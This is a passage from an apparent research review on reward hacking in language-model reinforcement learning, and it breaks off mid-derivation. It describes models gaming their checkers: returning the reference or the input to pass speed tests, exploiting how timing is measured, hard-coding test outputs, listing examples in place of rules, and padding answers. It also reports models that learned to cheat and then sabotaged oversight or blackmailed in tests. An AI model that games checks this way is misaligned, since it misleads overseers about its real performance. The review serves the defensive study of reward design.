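- 2 for one that takes at least about 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch;
- 3 for one that also beats PyTorch's compiler by that margin.

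Returning the reference earns 1, the same as a genuine kernel that runs ten times slower, so a model that writes slow but correct kernels gains nothing by copying the reference instead. Modest speedups also raise the reward much more than under the *Kevin* formula. Suppose failed attempts score −1 and successful ones reach the top level. Attempting the task then earns more on average than copying once half the attempts succeed, even if the kernels are only 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch. Under the *Kevin* formula, the same kernels would have to work 93% of the time.

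Tehrani and colleagues use a third formula, which adds 1 to the speedup, subtracts 1.8, and applies a logistic function to map the result to a value between 0 and 1. The next table shows the scores all three formulas give the same outputs without the checks for copying. For simplicity, the calculations assume that PyTorch runs at the same speed with and without its compiler. The last row shows the scores for a shortcut, explained below, that returns the program's input.

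| Output | *Kevin* | GPT-5 training | *CUDA Agent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect kernel | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Correct kernel at half speed | 0.8 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Reference returned unchanged | 1.3 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Correct kernel at double speed | 2.3 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Shortcut with a reported speedup of 374 | 374.3 | 1.00 | 3 |

All three formulas give the reference a higher reward than a failure, so they still reinforce copies in groups where everything else fails. The four-level reward can also reward a slightly altered copy. A program that just applied PyTorch's compiler to the reference would earn 2 wherever the compiler gives a significant speedup.

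Dai and colleagues therefore kept separate protections against copying. Their software blocks calls to PyTorch's ready-made neural network functions while the kernel runs, however those calls are written in the code. File permissions stop the model from editing the test scripts. The researchers also removed training tasks whose output was constant or nearly the same for different inputs, because a program could pass those by returning a fixed answer.

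The model trained with the four-level reward beat PyTorch's compiler on 96.8% of KernelBench tasks. When the researchers used raw speedup as the reward instead, the model beat the compiler on only 60.4%, although the share of correct programs fell only from 98.8% to 96.8%. They attribute the difference to extreme values and to raw speedup favoring tasks that are easy to accelerate. The comparison supports using the four-level reward to get faster kernels, but it measured correctness and speed, so it doesn't show how much the reward reduced copying.

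### Returning the input of a calculation

A program can also earn a reward by returning the data it receives. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked seven leading models to write kernels, without training any of them. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. KernelBench tested it on random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input.

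GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the input had 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size used in the test. If so, the program returned the input without calculating anything. For any other size, it ran a correct kernel. KernelBench reported a 374-fold speedup. The prompt included the code that generated the test data, which specified both the size and the range of the numbers.

Most of the checks above would miss this program. It contains a working custom kernel that the main class refers to, so it passes a reachability search, and it doesn't need to call PyTorch's ReLU. Testing it on inputs of a different size wouldn't expose it, because they would trigger the correct kernel. Testing it on more random numbers from the same range wouldn't help either, because returning the input is correct for all of them.

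Zhang and colleagues instead kept the size fixed and changed the values. They tested each kernel on the original inputs, on inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on inputs with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs exposed the ReLU shortcut because the correct output was then zero everywhere. They kept the size fixed because good kernels often depend on it, and they didn't want to penalize this. For example, a programmer who knows that a loop will always run 64 times can write faster code for it.

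On 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed one of the new ones. This percentage doesn't measure how often models cheated, because a single model's failure was enough to count a task, and some of the kernels had ordinary numerical errors, such as a variance formula that becomes inaccurate when the inputs are large.

The new tests also let some shortcuts through. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, examined the 453 kernels that passed every test and still ran faster than PyTorch. Claude flagged 14 and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, but they agreed on only six. The researchers reviewed these six and judged four to be shortcuts and two to be legitimate uses of a known size. In one shortcut, the kernel matched predictions with the wrong labels, but the error was hidden because the task asked only for an average over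 about a billion random values.

Compared with the other judge, GPT-5.5 raised extra flags mostly for unusual inputs, such as values that aren't valid numbers, rather than for attempts to exploit the test. In training, a judge that strict would deny reward to some useful kernels. But the audit doesn't measure the accuracy of the judge that Tehrani and colleagues used, because that judge had different instructions and examined kernels that hadn't first been screened with the new tests.

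Zhang and colleagues then removed the test inputs and their sizes from the prompt and had the models write the four kernels again. None of the earlier shortcuts worked without this information, but hiding it also removes the sizes that legitimate kernels use to run faster.

Handing back ordinary library code can also look like progress if the baseline is too slow. KernelBench timed PyTorch with TF32, a faster mode of arithmetic, switched off, though one line of code turns it on. A program could therefore call the same NVIDIA library that PyTorch uses, with TF32 enabled, and show a large speedup without a better kernel. When Zhang and colleagues enabled TF32 for the reference too, GPT-5.5's average speedup on tasks that chain several operations fell from 1.67 to 0.88. The copy score of 1.3 under the *Kevin* formula is therefore a minimum, because a copy with one setting changed may score higher.

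### Kernel exploits that do not copy the reference

Models trained to write fast kernels also exploit the way their speed is timed. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 82 of the 250 programs from its initial training (32.8%) moved work to a separate queue on the graphics processor that KernelBench didn't time. The reported overall speedup was 18-fold, although the calculations were no faster. Other programs reduced the size of the task or returned an object that postponed the calculation until timing had ended.

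In an exploit closer to copying, the program stored an earlier output and returned it when a new input appeared at the same memory address. The stored output should have been wrong for the new input, but it was occasionally close enough to pass because the test allowed small numerical differences.

The figure of 32.8% is one of the few measured rates of reward hacking in kernel training, but it counts timing exploits and doesn't measure how often models return the reference. The distinction also affects which defenses work. Li, Wang and colleagues have a second model inspect a program when its reward jumps sharply. This is a sensible way to catch a false speedup of 18, but a copied reference has a speedup of 1 and might never trigger the inspection.

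Their prompts also gave the model two earlier kernels with their scores, so that it could compare them and write a better one. Returning the faster of the two would earn that kernel's score again. They don't list this among the exploits, but in such a setup the score for copying an example rises as the examples improve, and can be much higher than the score for copying the original reference.

### Listing examples instead of finding the rule

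Rule induction gives the model only examples, rather than the working program it receives in kernel writing, and the model has to find what the examples have in common. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a short logical rule that separated the two groups.

Suppose train 0 has a red car and travels east, while train 1 has a blue car and travels west. A suitable rule is "a train travels east if it has a red car." But the model could also answer "train 0 travels east." Both answers pass if the checker tests only whether the answer labels each train in the prompt correctly. The second answer repeats a label from the prompt and would be useless for a new train.

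The listing earns as much as a real rule, so the reward gives training no reason to prefer the rule.

Helff and colleagues detect listings by renaming the trains and cars. They keep the colors and other properties the same and test the model's original answer on the renamed version. A rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name anymore. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones.

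The table shows results on the 250 hardest tasks. Low, medium and high refer to how much reasoning the model does before answering.

| Model | Tasks solved with a real rule | Tasks passed with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 44% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 23% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, low | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% |
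| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% |

A checker that used only the original names would have counted about 77% of these tasks as solved by GPT-5 nano, although the model found a real rule for only 3%. Overall, shortcuts became more common as the tasks got harder. No model used more than two shortcuts on the 250 easiest tasks, but GPT-5 nano used 37 on the next 250. This fits Baronio and colleagues' explanation for copied kernels, that models exploit the reward when the task is too hard for them. But difficulty alone isn't enough to produce shortcuts, since GPT-4.5 did as badly as GPT-5 nano on the hardest tasks and never used one.

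With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini produced more real rules but also more shortcuts. Some shortcuts looked like real rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote a statement about any train, but its conditions just listed named cars. A checker that required only the form of a rule would have accepted this answer, but the renaming test rejected it.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, because they found none in models trained without it. But they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models used no shortcuts despite having had this training, which weakens the comparison. OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training than OLMo-3, produced 13 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks.

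Their training experiment gives better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming checker. With the original checker, scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original tasks then kept rising while the score on the renamed tasks leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The reward was the only difference between the two runs, so the original checker very probably caused the shortcuts. The experiment covered only one type of task and one model size.

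### Lookup tables in code repair

Software tests can also contain answers for a model to copy. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained two Gemma models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, to fix faulty programs. The prompt contained the faulty code and some tests, each with an input and the expected output. The reward depended on passing those tests.

Suppose a model is asked to repair a program that should return the absolute value of a number, and the tests expect 3 for the input 3 and 2 for the input −2. The model can pass by fixing the calculation or by writing a lookup table that stores these two inputs with their answers. On the input −5, the repaired program returns 5, but the table has no entry.

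Returning the faulty program unchanged, by contrast, leaves the failing tests failing, so a model gains more by copying the expected outputs from the prompt than by copying the code. Rewarding only newly fixed tests, a form of reward reweighting, therefore has limited benefit. It removes the credit for unchanged code, but a lookup table of the expected outputs fixes every visible test and would still earn full reward.

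Jia and colleagues focused mainly on the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The model could write a page about searching for the bug and then produce a lookup table, so someone reading the reasoning would think it had repaired the program. They argue that in these cases the model bases its answer directly on the prompt, not on the written reasoning.

Jia and colleagues tried several changes to the training update to discourage this. In one, the software blocks the answer's direct access to the prompt while calculating the update, so that training can strengthen only the connections that pass through the reasoning. The model still has the whole prompt when it writes, and the reward stays the same. They found that their changes made reward hacking easier to see in the reasoning, which would help a monitor that reads it. However, a lookup table still earns full reward unless someone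 acts on what the monitor finds.

### Why copied code needs different tests

Hidden tests can expose lookup tables, listed examples and the ReLU shortcut, because these are right only for cases the model could see or predict. Unlike an unchanged grid or molecule, which is usually wrong, a returned PyTorch reference is right for every input, so it passes hidden tests too. But the model did not write a kernel, so a designer has to check which code ran or reward a real improvement in speed.

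Measures of copied text are also less useful for code. Counting matching words can find a passage repeated in an answer, but a class that inherits from the reference can run the whole program with one line, so little text matches. A genuine kernel may repeat much of the reference's setup code and still replace the calculation that matters.

The successful hidden tests changed something that the copy depended on and left the real task the same. A rule about red cars still holds when the trains are renamed, and a correct ReLU kernel still works when the signs of its inputs are reversed. What a test changes matters more than how many tests there are. A single negative input would have exposed the ReLU shortcut, which a thousand more positive inputs would have missed.

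Designers can look for these weaknesses before training a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means running many trial outputs through it to find wrong ones that it accepts. It warns that a checker limited to visible tests can reward code that doesn't perform the intended function. Lookup tables built from those tests and programs that return their input are easy trial outputs to generate. For kernel tasks, the trials should also include the reference program and disguised versions of it. These produce correct results, so a search limited to wrong answers would miss them.

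## Padding, repetition and token answers under the same kinds of reward

Copying is an easy way to raise a score based on overlap or partial credit. A model can also pad its answer with extra items, repeat itself, or write almost nothing. Which of these works depends on what the score doesn't measure.

### Rewards that count only what the answer includes

Many rewards compare a list of items in the output with a reference list. Recall is the share of the reference items that the output includes. Precision is the share of the output's items that are in the reference. If the reward is recall alone, an extra item can raise the score but never lower it.

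Suppose a human reviewer found three faults in an essay, and the reward compares a model's critiques with that list. The model's best critique has a 90% chance of matching a listed fault. Its next three have chances of 60%, 50% and 30%, and any others have a 10% chance each. The table shows the average scores as the model writes more critiques, assuming no two match the same fault. The last column multiplies recall by a length factor, which is 1 for up to three critiques and 3 divided by the number of critiques beyond that.

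| Critiques written | Average matches | Recall | Precision | F1 | Recall × length factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Recall keeps rising as critiques are added, so a model rewarded for recall does best by writing as many as possible. Precision, by contrast, is highest when the model writes only its safest critique. F1, which combines the two, equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of items in both lists. An extra item therefore raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. The fourth critique has a 30% chance, just below the 33% threshold, so F1 peaks at three critiques. The length factor moves the peak for recall to three as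 well.

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a model that answers chemistry questions by calling software tools. When trained with recall of the correct tool names as the reward, the model reached 98.25% recall but only 19.70% precision, so about four in five of its calls matched nothing in the reference solutions. Switching the reward to F1 removed the problem.

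Partial credit for wrong answers can encourage similar listing. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long documents, with extra reward for meeting a rubric. When wrong answers could also earn the extra reward, training pushed the model toward listing plausible names from the documents. Its average test score was 57.1, compared with 59.0 when only correct answers could earn the extra reward. Its total training reward was still higher, because every answer could earn some rubric credit.

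Rubrics often work like recall, since they give credit for each required point and ignore the rest of the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's answers to medical questions before and after training on a rubric-based reward. Language-model judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The checks against the rubric were accurate, but the rubric left out important faults.

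*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes adding precision to rubric rewards. The method splits each answer into small units and measures the share that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of this share and the rubric score, so a high value on one can't fully make up for a low value on the other.

### Repetition and synonyms under F1

F1 discourages padding only if the scorer counts the extra items correctly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to critique two answers and choose the better one. A correct choice is weak evidence of good judgment, because a random guess is right half the time. In several leading models, 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. Wang and colleagues therefore also rewarded critiques that resembled those of human reviewers.

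The critique reward first measured this resemblance by recall. The model learned to write too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. The reward then used F1 instead, but in longer runs the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and the critique reward kept rising while the reward for choosing the better answer fell. The paper doesn't report how many critiques the model wrote or how often it repeated them.

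Repetition shouldn't raise F1 if the scorer recognizes duplicates. The paper doesn't explain why it did, but the language model comparing the critiques may have counted each repeat as a new match. Suppose the human reviewers made two critiques and the model made four, only one of which matched one of theirs. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33. If the model writes the matching critique three more times and the scorer counts all four copies, precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53. The model would then receive the full critique reward, which the researchers gave whenever F1 exceeded 0.5 and the model had chosen the better answer.

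Wang and colleagues told the scorer to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques. Repetition is easier to catch in tool calls than in prose because tool calls have a fixed form. Dariani and colleagues' stricter F1 reward counts every call, including repeats, so calling the same tool again with the same arguments lowers precision. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trained a model to write very long texts, found that the model sometimes repeated itself in different words. The model also added sophisticated terms that scored higher under the learned reward, even where they weren't needed.

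Recall had looked like the best measure before training. Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques by hand and compared the labels with each scorer's results. When the strongest scorer counted all the points in each critique, it agreed with the labels 93.9% of the time using recall and 85.7% using F1. When it counted only the main points, both measures reached 91.8%. A score can therefore be accurate on ordinary outputs and still be easy to exploit, because training produces outputs that were rare in the original test.

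In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness in F1. They trained a model to watch a video and list the emotions a person showed. Human labelers might write "happy" where the model writes "joyful", so the scorer groups synonyms and counts groups instead of words. The trained model produced long lists of emotion words.

Suppose the labels are "happy" and "surprised". Answering "happy" gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Adding "joyful", "cheerful" and "delighted" changes neither number if the scorer puts all four words in one group, and each extra word is another chance to match a label. A wrong word from a new group still lowers precision, so the padding that avoids a penalty is mainly synonyms.

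Lian and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a length factor whenever the model wrote more words than the human labelers. In the table, y is the number of labels and o is the number of words the model wrote. In the example, y is 3 and o is 6.

| Length factor | Value in the example | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 |
| log y / log o | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| y / o | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (o − y + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |

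All three factors stopped the long lists. The strictest one also made the reward deteriorate during training, so the researchers preferred the other two. The differences in test score are small, and the test ignores synonyms as the reward did, so it gives no credit for a more readable list. The logarithmic factor is the mildest in this example but the harshest when there is only one label, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and writing a second word would remove the whole reward.

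### Rewards that ignore where the output was cut off

Padding can also raise the reward when the scorer receives only part of an output. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries at TikTok, using the last video the user watched as context. A query has no single correct rewrite, so the reward depends mainly on whether TikTok's relevance model scores videos that users clicked higher than those they ignored.

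During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week while the reward kept improving. One of the two causes Wen and colleagues found was that the model was adding phrases that covered several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to texts with more matching keywords, and the clicked videos usually covered more topics than the ignored ones. The extra phrases therefore raised the score for clicked videos more than for ignored ones.

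The second cause was a limit of 30 tokens per rewrite. The software cut off anything longer, and the relevance model scored the first 30 tokens with no indication that the rewrite was unfinished. A rewrite that stopped in the middle of a phrase could therefore get as high a reward as a complete one.

The researchers multiplied the reward by two small penalties, one for rewrites longer than 25 tokens and one for rewrites that reach the limit. Together, the penalties reduce the reward of a 30-token rewrite by only about 3%. To test the penalties, the researchers trained two models on the same week of data and evaluated both on the following week.

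| Measure | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Average relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

The shorter rewrites were also more relevant, so the padding had not been helping the search. Small penalties could have this effect because training compares the best two and worst two of 30 sampled rewrites, and even a small change in reward can affect which rewrites are in those groups. However, the comparison used only one training run of each kind.

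Wen and colleagues noticed the problem because they tracked length and the share of rewrites that reached the limit, as well as the reward, which would not have revealed it by itself. They later used such measures to decide whether to deploy each week's new model. Over five months they rejected four of 20 candidates, three of them only because of these measures.

### Credit for the right format

A reward for format can encourage a model to write answers with the right form but little content. A small test in 2026 isolated this effect by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school math problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step working, with the final answer between two tags. The experimenter ran GRPO with three rewards and measured accuracy by checking the last number in each response.

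| Reward | Correct format, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number anywhere in the response | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 70% correct number, 30% format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

After 20 training steps with the format-only reward, 97% of responses had the right format, but accuracy had fallen to 0.060. The reward did not depend on correct answers, so it did nothing to preserve the model's ability to solve the problems. Working through a problem may even have lowered the reward, because a response that ran past the 512-token limit would never reach the closing tag.

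Rewarding only the number had the opposite effect. Accuracy improved, but the format almost disappeared. Combining the two rewards improved both. A format reward therefore needs a reward for correctness alongside it, but is not harmful in itself. These were single runs evaluated on 50 problems, so large changes are more reliable than small ones.

A model trained with a correctness reward can still stop writing out its reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to predict which of two research ideas would work better, and rewarded it for the final choice and the format. Near the end of about 24,000 training steps, the responses became very long and the reward dropped sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the format and the choice, and the reward returned to its earlier level.

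The paper calls this reward hacking, but whether it is depends on the goal. The short answers contained no explanation but received about as much reward as the earlier ones with reasoning, so they may be just as good for a user who wants only a prediction. The single-digit answers to grid puzzles were a clearer failure, because they had the right format but were almost never correct.

### Whether harmless tricks change behavior elsewhere

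Padding a list of emotions does little damage, but learning to exploit one reward could make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They first observed it when models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained four models to imitate harmless tricks. The training data contained more than a thousand short examples in which a user sets a simple task, such as writing a poem or a function, and explains how they will grade it. The assistant then exploits the grading method instead of doing the task well. After training, the models also exploited grading methods in new tasks. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers in unrelated conversations too, though not every model did.

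*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the wider misalignment with this dataset. Models trained on similar examples without the cheating did not become misaligned, which suggests that the cheating caused the misalignment. The replication was not fully independent because the two teams shared an author.

Tan and colleagues also found that training examples can make a model somewhat misaligned even if they aren't harmful and don't involve cheating. This happened to models trained to express unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. In all these cases, the effect was much weaker when the training prompts told the model that it was a malicious assistant and the researchers removed this instruction before testing. They suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

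These experiments trained models to imitate written examples. Studies of reinforcement learning, in which the model finds or selects exploits from its own outputs, have had mixed results. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models trained this way that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users in tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, but did find more deception and sabotage of oversight.

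Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the wider effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used GRPO to train on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into the program. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

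Jose and Stastny then measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two workplace scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misalignment scores rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but scored about the same as models that had not learned to cheat.

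Other open models have shown weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained OLMo and GPT-OSS models on programming problems. The models consistently learned to cheat, but misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. Even in the clearest cases, misalignment scores were only about 4–12%.

In another 2026 experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wider range of coding tasks without telling them about any exploits. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes cheated on new kinds of tasks, but their scores on tests of broader misalignment stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Both were capable of becoming misaligned, since they did so when the researchers instead trained them on written examples of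 bad behavior.

Models can respond differently to the same training examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two. The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping training earlier may prevent some of the misalignment. It is unclear whether this also applies to reward hacking, because the study didn't train models on it.

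None of these experiments isolated the effect of learning to return an input unchanged. The closest exploit was writing expected test outputs into a program, which copies answers rather than the material the model was supposed to change. The model could also recognize that it was defeating a test, whereas a model that returns a molecule unchanged may have failed to find a better one. If wider misalignment depends on the model associating its behavior with cheating, copying may be less likely to cause it. The results on unusual tastes are a reason for caution, since those examples didn't involve cheating either. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same editing tasks, with a reward that favors unchanged outputs for one and real edits for the other, then compare their behavior on unrelated tasks.

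## Penalties, filters and limits on drift

The most direct remedy for copying is a copy penalty, which lowers the reward when an output repeats its input. Designers can also discard suspicious outputs, repair the reward function, or use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behavior.

### What a penalty counts as copying

An exact-match penalty applies only when the output is identical to the input. An n-gram penalty applies to runs of n or more consecutive elements that match the input, such as the five-word runs in the experiments on document-based answers. A graded penalty applies to every matching element, wherever it is.

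The table shows these penalties applied to the 100-cell grid in which eight cells must change. Each penalty subtracts 0.3 from the reward for an unchanged copy. The n-gram penalty is based on runs of at least five matching cells, read row by row. The calculations assume that the eight cells are side by side and that a failed attempt has 30 wrong cells, all different from the input.

| Output | No penalty | Exact match | Runs of five | Graded |
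|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Copy with one correct cell ruined | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Copy with every fifth cell altered | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Failed attempt | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Correct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A model can escape the exact-match penalty by changing one cell. Even if this ruins a correct cell, the model loses only 0.01 in reward and avoids a penalty of 0.3. The success rate above which attempting the puzzle earns more reward than copying therefore falls only from 73% to 70%. A small rewording similarly got past word bans in GPU kernel training.

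The n-gram penalty is harder to evade in a grid than in text, because the model has to alter every fifth cell, which makes many correct cells wrong. At this weight, though, the altered copy still scores slightly higher than the correct answer, which is penalized for the long runs of input it has to keep. In text, the model can replace every fifth word with a synonym and keep most of the meaning.

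The graded penalty catches both kinds of near-copy, but it also lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.28, because a correct answer must keep 92 cells unchanged. A correct answer still earns the most, but a failed attempt earns less than a copy, so a model that rarely succeeds still does better by copying. Attempting the puzzle now earns a higher average reward than copying only when the success rate is above about 56%.

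A higher weight λ on the graded penalty would lower this threshold further, but it would also weaken the reward for leaving correct cells alone. Each cell contributes the following amounts, in hundredths of a point.

| What the model does with a cell | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Keeps a correct value | 1 − λ |
| Ruins a correct value | 0 |
| Keeps a wrong value | −λ |
| Replaces a wrong value with another wrong value | 0 |
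| Replaces a wrong value with the right one | 1 |

Failed attempts earn more reward than copies once λ exceeds about 0.73. At that value, keeping a correct cell earns only about a quarter of what it would without the penalty. At λ = 1 the model gains nothing by preserving the 92 correct cells, and above 1 it gains reward by making them wrong.

### How large the penalty should be

An exact-match penalty doesn't have this side effect on correct answers, as long as the input always needs some change. The penalty only has to exceed the difference in score between an exact copy and a failed attempt to make the copy worth less. That difference is 0.22 in the example, but it varies between prompts and would be 0.28 if only two cells had to change. A designer who uses one penalty for the whole training set therefore has to base it on the prompts with the highest copy scores.

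A very large penalty causes its own problem in GRPO because it increases the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The next table shows a group with one copy, two failures and one success.

| Output | Reward, penalty 0.3 | Advantage | Reward, penalty 5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.62 | −0.93 | −4.08 | −1.73 |
| Failed attempt | 0.70 | −0.38 | 0.70 | +0.53 |
| Failed attempt | 0.70 | −0.38 | 0.70 | +0.53 |
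| Success | 1.00 | +1.69 | 1.00 | +0.67 |

With the larger penalty, the update reinforces the failures almost as strongly as the success, so the model learns to avoid copying but learns little about solving the puzzle.

No penalty helps once every output in a group is an identical copy, because the advantages stay at zero. A designer therefore has to introduce the penalty while the model still produces some outputs that aren't copies.

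### Simplifying Catalan sentences

In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) trained IberianLLM-7B-Instruct with GRPO to simplify sentences. They used an exact-match penalty but exempted sentences that need no change.

Their reward starts from SARI, which compares an output with the original sentence and a human simplification. It scores the words the model added, deleted and kept on a scale from 0 to 100. The full reward is

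R = max(0, SARI/100 − P_copy) × P_len

The penalty P_copy is 0.5 if the model returns the original sentence when the human simplification is different, and 0 otherwise. The untrained model's average SARI on one Catalan test was about 48 out of 100, so a copy with a typical score would lose its whole reward.

P_len deals with a fault the researchers had already seen. The model often failed to stop and kept writing until it reached the length limit. The extra text often raised SARI, because more words meant more chances to match the human simplification. P_len is 1 if the output has at most five words more than the human version. Beyond that, it is

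exp(−4 × extra words / words in the human version)

If the human version has 20 words, an output of 25 words keeps its full reward. At 26 words it keeps 30%, and at 30 words it keeps 14%.

The training data came from ASSET, a collection of 2,000 English sentences with ten human simplifications each. The researchers trained one model on the English original and two more on machine translations into Catalan and Spanish, then tested all three on Catalan sentences. The table gives SARI scores on the Catalan translation of ASSET and on iDEM, a set of simplifications written by experts.

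| Training data | ASSET in Catalan | iDEM |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.75 | 43.31 |
| Catalan translation | 50.42 | 42.82 |
| Spanish translation | 49.77 | 42.47 |
| English original | 50.41 | 44.50 |

The iDEM result is more reliable than the ASSET result, because the same ASSET sentence could appear in both training and testing with different human simplifications. Some of the gain on ASSET may therefore come from the model having already seen the sentences. On iDEM, only the model trained on English improved significantly. The researchers trained each model only once, and they acknowledge that SARI agrees poorly with human judgments.

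During training, the share of outputs that triggered the length penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0% and 5%. The researchers did not report a similar count of copies or a run without the copy penalty, so that penalty's effect is unknown. They added it to discourage copying, but the problem they reported was overlong output.

SARI may already have discouraged copying. A copy adds no words, so it gets no credit for additions when the human simplification contains new ones. Running the reward code on the unchanged training sentences would show how much reward a copy received without the penalty.

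The exemption probably also had little effect. Before training, the researchers used BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, to remove pairs whose two sentences were nearly the same. This would normally remove any pair in which the human left the sentence unchanged, so the model had few or no chances to learn when copying was right. The study doesn't show whether the model learned to rewrite sentences that were already simple.

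### Reasoning that repeats its own answer

A model can also copy from one part of its output to another. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a model to play film characters. Given a video clip, descriptions of the characters and the dialogue so far, the model describes the scene, reasons about how to respond, and writes the character's next line.

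One part of the reward measures whether the description and reasoning are useful. A second model, which doesn't change during training, calculates the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference line, once with the original prompt and once with the trained model's description and reasoning added. This part of the reward is the increase in that average when they are added.

The model could exploit this by drafting its line in the reasoning. If the draft resembled the reference line, the line would become easier to predict even though the reasoning explained nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore delete reasoning sentences that copy the model's answer before they calculate the increase. They also subtract a penalty for wording that the reasoning and answer share:

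reward = log-probability with the cleaned text − log-probability with the prompt alone − copy penalty

If the cleaned text raises the average log-probability from −3.0 to −2.5 and the copy penalty is 0.2, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Having the software delete copied sentences makes it easier to choose the size of the penalty. Without the deletion, the penalty would have to exceed the reward gained by copying, which would vary from line to line. Once the copied sentences are gone, even a small penalty makes copying a net loss.

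When the researchers removed this whole part of the reward, the average score from a language-model judge fell from 73.1 to 69.9, about the same as the 69.8 the model scored before reinforcement learning. This result supports rewarding useful reasoning, but the researchers removed the copy penalty along with the rest, so the penalty's own effect is again unknown.

### How much copying a KL penalty allows

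A KL penalty limits copying only to the extent that it limits learning in general, because it doesn't detect copies. The formula for the ideal result of training with such a penalty has a short derivation.

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to output y, and let π_ref(y) be its probability under the reference model. Training with a KL penalty of weight β tries to maximize

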